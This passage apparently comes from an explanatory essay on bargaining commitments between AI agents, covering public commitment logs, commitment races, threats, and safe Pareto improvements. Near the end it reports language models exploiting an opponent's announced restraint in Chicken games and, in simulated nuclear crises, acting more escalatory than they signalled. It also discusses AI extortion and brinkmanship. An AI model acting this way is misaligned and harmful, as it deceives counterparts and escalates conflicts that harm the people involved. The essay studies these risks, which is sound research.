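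Huck and Müller's results support the reply. In each version of their experiment, 20 pairs of economics students played five rounds, changing partners each time. When 1% of reports were wrong, the number of leaders who used their advantage rose from 13 to 19, and when 10% were wrong, it rose from 7 to 14. But when all reports were correct, it fell from 15 to 14, which the researchers put down to boredom.

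C is unlikely to misread a number in a signed log entry. C is more likely to misjudge B's position because the wording is vague or the log hasn't yet published a release.

The cost of checking the log may matter more. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) proves that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the first move makes commitment worthless. The reasoning resembles Bagwell's, since a follower that is sure what the leader did won't pay to look. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment when the follower can pay for a more precise view. B can avoid the problem of costly checking by sending C the entry and its inclusion proof for free.

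### How exposing contradictions makes commitments believable

Suppose B promises D that it will never accept fewer than 60 machines. The data centre wants the deal to go through, so it gives B a discount in return for a second promise, to accept whatever share C leaves. If C insists on 60, B can't keep both promises. But if C sees only the promise to D, it will leave B at least 60.

In the Chicken table, C does better by giving way unless it is more than 80% sure that B will back down. Suppose that 90% of buyers who promise never to yield have also signed the opposite promise with someone else, and would back down. C should then ignore all such promises and stand firm, even though some are sincere.

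Now suppose a log reveals 95% of the contradictory promises. If C searches the log and finds none, the chance that B really won't yield rises from 10% to about 69%, so C gives way. The data centre benefits too, because it can check that B hasn't promised anyone else that it will hold out for 60.

The data centre wants to rely on B's promise, so it has a reason to log it. But B's principal may have privately told B to settle for 40, and neither B nor its principal would log that.

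The same log makes threats more believable. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that credible commitments can stabilise deals that benefit everyone but also make threats more efficient. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems able to commit could engage in extortion and brinkmanship.

### Commitment races

If the buyer that commits first gets 60 machines, both buyers will want to commit first. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this incentive can lead agents to commit before they have thought carefully, sometimes with disastrous results.

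An agent that chooses only by expected consequences, ignoring how a situation came about, will threaten others if it expects them to give in. It will also give in to a credible threat, even if the other side created the threat on purpose. B and C therefore each gain by committing first, but if both commit without knowing of the other's commitment, they lose everything.

Which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it decides, not necessarily on clock time. Suppose B logs its commitment at 9:00, and C commits at 9:05 without reading the log. B gains nothing from being earlier, because its entry had no effect on C. If C can predict on Sunday that B will commit on Monday, perhaps by running a copy of B's model, B's commitment may influence C before B has made it, and timestamps can't show that influence.

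Agents that only want to be treated fairly can end up in the same trap. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies but judge fairness by different standards. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

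Suppose B can use at most 60 of the 100 machines and C can use all of them. The Nash solution gives each buyer 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives B 37.5 and C 62.5 (they could share a machine). If B commits to the Nash solution and C commits to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they demand 112.5 machines in total and get none.

One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this problem. Kokotajlo agrees that they would want to learn more before committing, but argues that the advantage of being early would still push them to commit too soon. People rarely get into such conflicts, but an AI could make a more drastic commitment by changing its own code, and could prove it to others more easily. Kokotajlo isn't certain that this is a big problem.

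### Does a fast log make the race worse?

A log that publishes entries immediately lets B prove to C that it has already committed. An agent that can sign within a millisecond of seeing the offer would get 60 machines every time. Buyers would have to compete on speed, and would leave the decision to programs that commit before anyone has considered whether committing is wise.

But B and C lose the lot only if neither backs down, and a fast log makes it less likely that both commit without seeing the other's entry. If C sees B's entry in time, it can still take 40 machines. Suppose each buyer commits at a random moment within an hour. If the log takes five minutes to publish an entry, the later buyer has about a 16% chance of committing before it can see the earlier entry. If the log takes one minute, the chance falls to about 3%.

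However, the agents may respond to a faster log by committing sooner, in which case it won't prevent clashes. If both commit within the first minute, a log with a one-minute delay can't show either agent the other's commitment in time, so they always clash.

Ordinary rental promises are much less dangerous than commitments that an agent makes mainly to change what someone else does. If B and C race to book the same machines, the loser can see that the machines are taken and look elsewhere.

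### Agents that don't give in

One view is that agents race to commit first only when learning about others' commitments would harm them. C gets fewer machines if it learns that B has committed, so it may prefer not to read the log. But ignoring the log is risky because B may already have committed.

C could instead read the log but respond according to a rule it chose in advance. Suppose C insists 20% of the time even when it knows that B won't yield. B then gets 60 machines 80% of the time, or 48 on average, which is less than the 50 it could get by being flexible. If B knows the rule, it has no reason to commit, and the same is true for any chance of insisting above one in six. But if B commits anyway, C gets 32 machines on average instead of 40.

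Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it picks the policy that looks best from its starting point and follows that policy whatever it learns later. Critics doubt that this ends races to commit first, because the policy depends on what the agent initially expected of others. B may have expected C to give way and committed before learning C's rule. Kokotajlo also points out that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents may race to become updateless. C could log its rule before the negotiation, but this might only move the race earlier.

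*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence, argues that agents don't need to hurry as long as they commit before looking at each other's commitments and respond to excessive demands in proportion. In its example, two agents each claim 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point that its own share falls below 51%. Both end up with 47%, so a small disagreement destroys only a small part of the pie.

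Within days, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might still benefit from making an exception for an opponent that became immovable without knowing about the exception. If agents make such exceptions, being immovable is an advantage again.

### Making clashes less costly

Making a clash less damaging can leave both B and C worse off. Suppose the data centre agrees to give each of them 30 machines if both insist. Insisting is then less risky, so in the new equilibrium each insists 50% of the time instead of 20%. They clash in 25% of cases, and each gets 45 machines on average, down from 48.

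A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) defines it as a change to the players' strategies that necessarily leaves all of them better off. B and C could accept the safety net but commit to bargain as though they would still lose everything in a clash. They would then clash in only 4% of cases, and each would get 30 machines in a clash and 49.2 on average.

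C still needs some assurance that B hasn't become more aggressive because of the safety net. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify only afterwards. A log could support such verification if B sealed its negotiating instructions before the parties discussed the safety net and opened them after the deal.

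Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. In its April 2026 research agenda, the center expects advanced AIs to use such agreements by default, but warns that AIs or their developers could rule them out by mistake, for example by making the wrong commitments too early. The center plans to test whether current models make this mistake. A log could create the same problem if it made hasty commitments permanent.

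### Choosing when to publish

The log's operator can influence the race through its rules, but each rule has a drawback:

| Rule | Failure it reduces | Failure it creates |
|---|---|---|
| **Publish at once** | C commits without knowing that B already has | The fastest agent gets the larger share |
| **Open entries in batches** | An agent wins by being a millisecond faster | B and C both insist without seeing each other's entries |
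| **Allow a cooling-off period** | A rash commitment leads to a clash | B can bluff and withdraw if C doesn't give way |
| **Make commitments expire** | An old mistake keeps causing clashes | C stalls until B's commitment lapses |
| **Refuse to log threats** | The log makes extortion more credible | Someone has to decide what counts as a threat |

The operator could collect sealed entries in batches, accepting them until noon and then having everyone open them. If two entries clashed, it could cancel both and let the buyers try again. But if a clash caused only a delay, both buyers would have little reason not to insist in every round.

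A cooling-off period lets B undo a mistake, but C can't believe B's commitment until the period ends. If both have committed, each will wait for the other to withdraw, and they will be playing Chicken again as the deadline approaches.

Expiry works better if the commitment lapses soon after the negotiation's deadline. If the deadline is midnight and B's commitment lapses an hour later, C can't wait it out, so the commitment gives B the bargaining power it wants. It also won't interfere with next week's negotiation.

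Threats are hard to define. If B logs "I won't accept fewer than 60 machines", it may be trying to bully C, or its program may really need 60. A ban on logging threats could also stop C from logging its rule for resisting bullies, and agents could still make threats elsewhere. An operator that rejected entries for being unfair would have to choose a standard of fairness, which is what the two AIs in Kokotajlo's example disagreed about.

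Immediate publication still seems best for ordinary rental promises. For bargaining positions, publishing in batches and having the positions expire soon after the deadline looks more promising, especially if a safe Pareto improvement makes the remaining conflicts less harmful.

### Experiments with language models

None of the experiments described here tests how agents behave with a shared log. The closest, *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), includes 379 Chicken scenarios based on AI risks. Without any intervention, both players chose the cautious option in 77% of cases on average across 15 models.

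Six models were then told that the other side had signed a binding agreement to be cautious, and mutual crashes rose from 6% to 38%. When the models were told only that the other side intended to be cautious, the rate was 26%. Both players had received the same message, and each apparently tried to take advantage of the other's restraint.

The prompts did not tell a player that it had made the same commitment as the other player, and nothing stopped it from taking the aggressive option. A log would show both commitments, and a penalty could discourage either player from breaking its own. The result is therefore evidence against telling agents only about the other side's commitments, and weaker evidence about what a complete log would do.

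*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested a setup closer to opening entries in batches. Pairs of small models played ten rounds of several games, including Snowdrift, which ranks the outcomes in the same order as Chicken. In half the runs, the players exchanged non-binding messages and saw them at the same time, before either player acted.

Without messages, both players changed their choice every round in 583 of 600 Snowdrift pairs using the model Qwen. They usually switched in step, so they cooperated in one round and clashed in the next. Across the four models tested, messages cut switching in Snowdrift by 51.6 percentage points and raised average payoffs. Revealing intentions at the same time can therefore help some models coordinate, but these results provide little evidence about messages that bind the sender.

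A good record on small commitments may also be a poor guide to large ones. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels they exceeded its signals 70% of the time.

*CoopEval* (2026) compares repeated play, reputation, contracts and mediators, but its four games do not include Chicken. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), *CoopEval* found that contracts and mediators sustained cooperation most effectively.

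Researchers could test a log by having pairs of agents divide the 100 machines, with a penalty for breaking any logged commitment. Some pairs would use a log that publishes entries immediately, and others a log that reveals them in batches. The researchers could then measure how quickly the agents commit and how often they lose all the machines.
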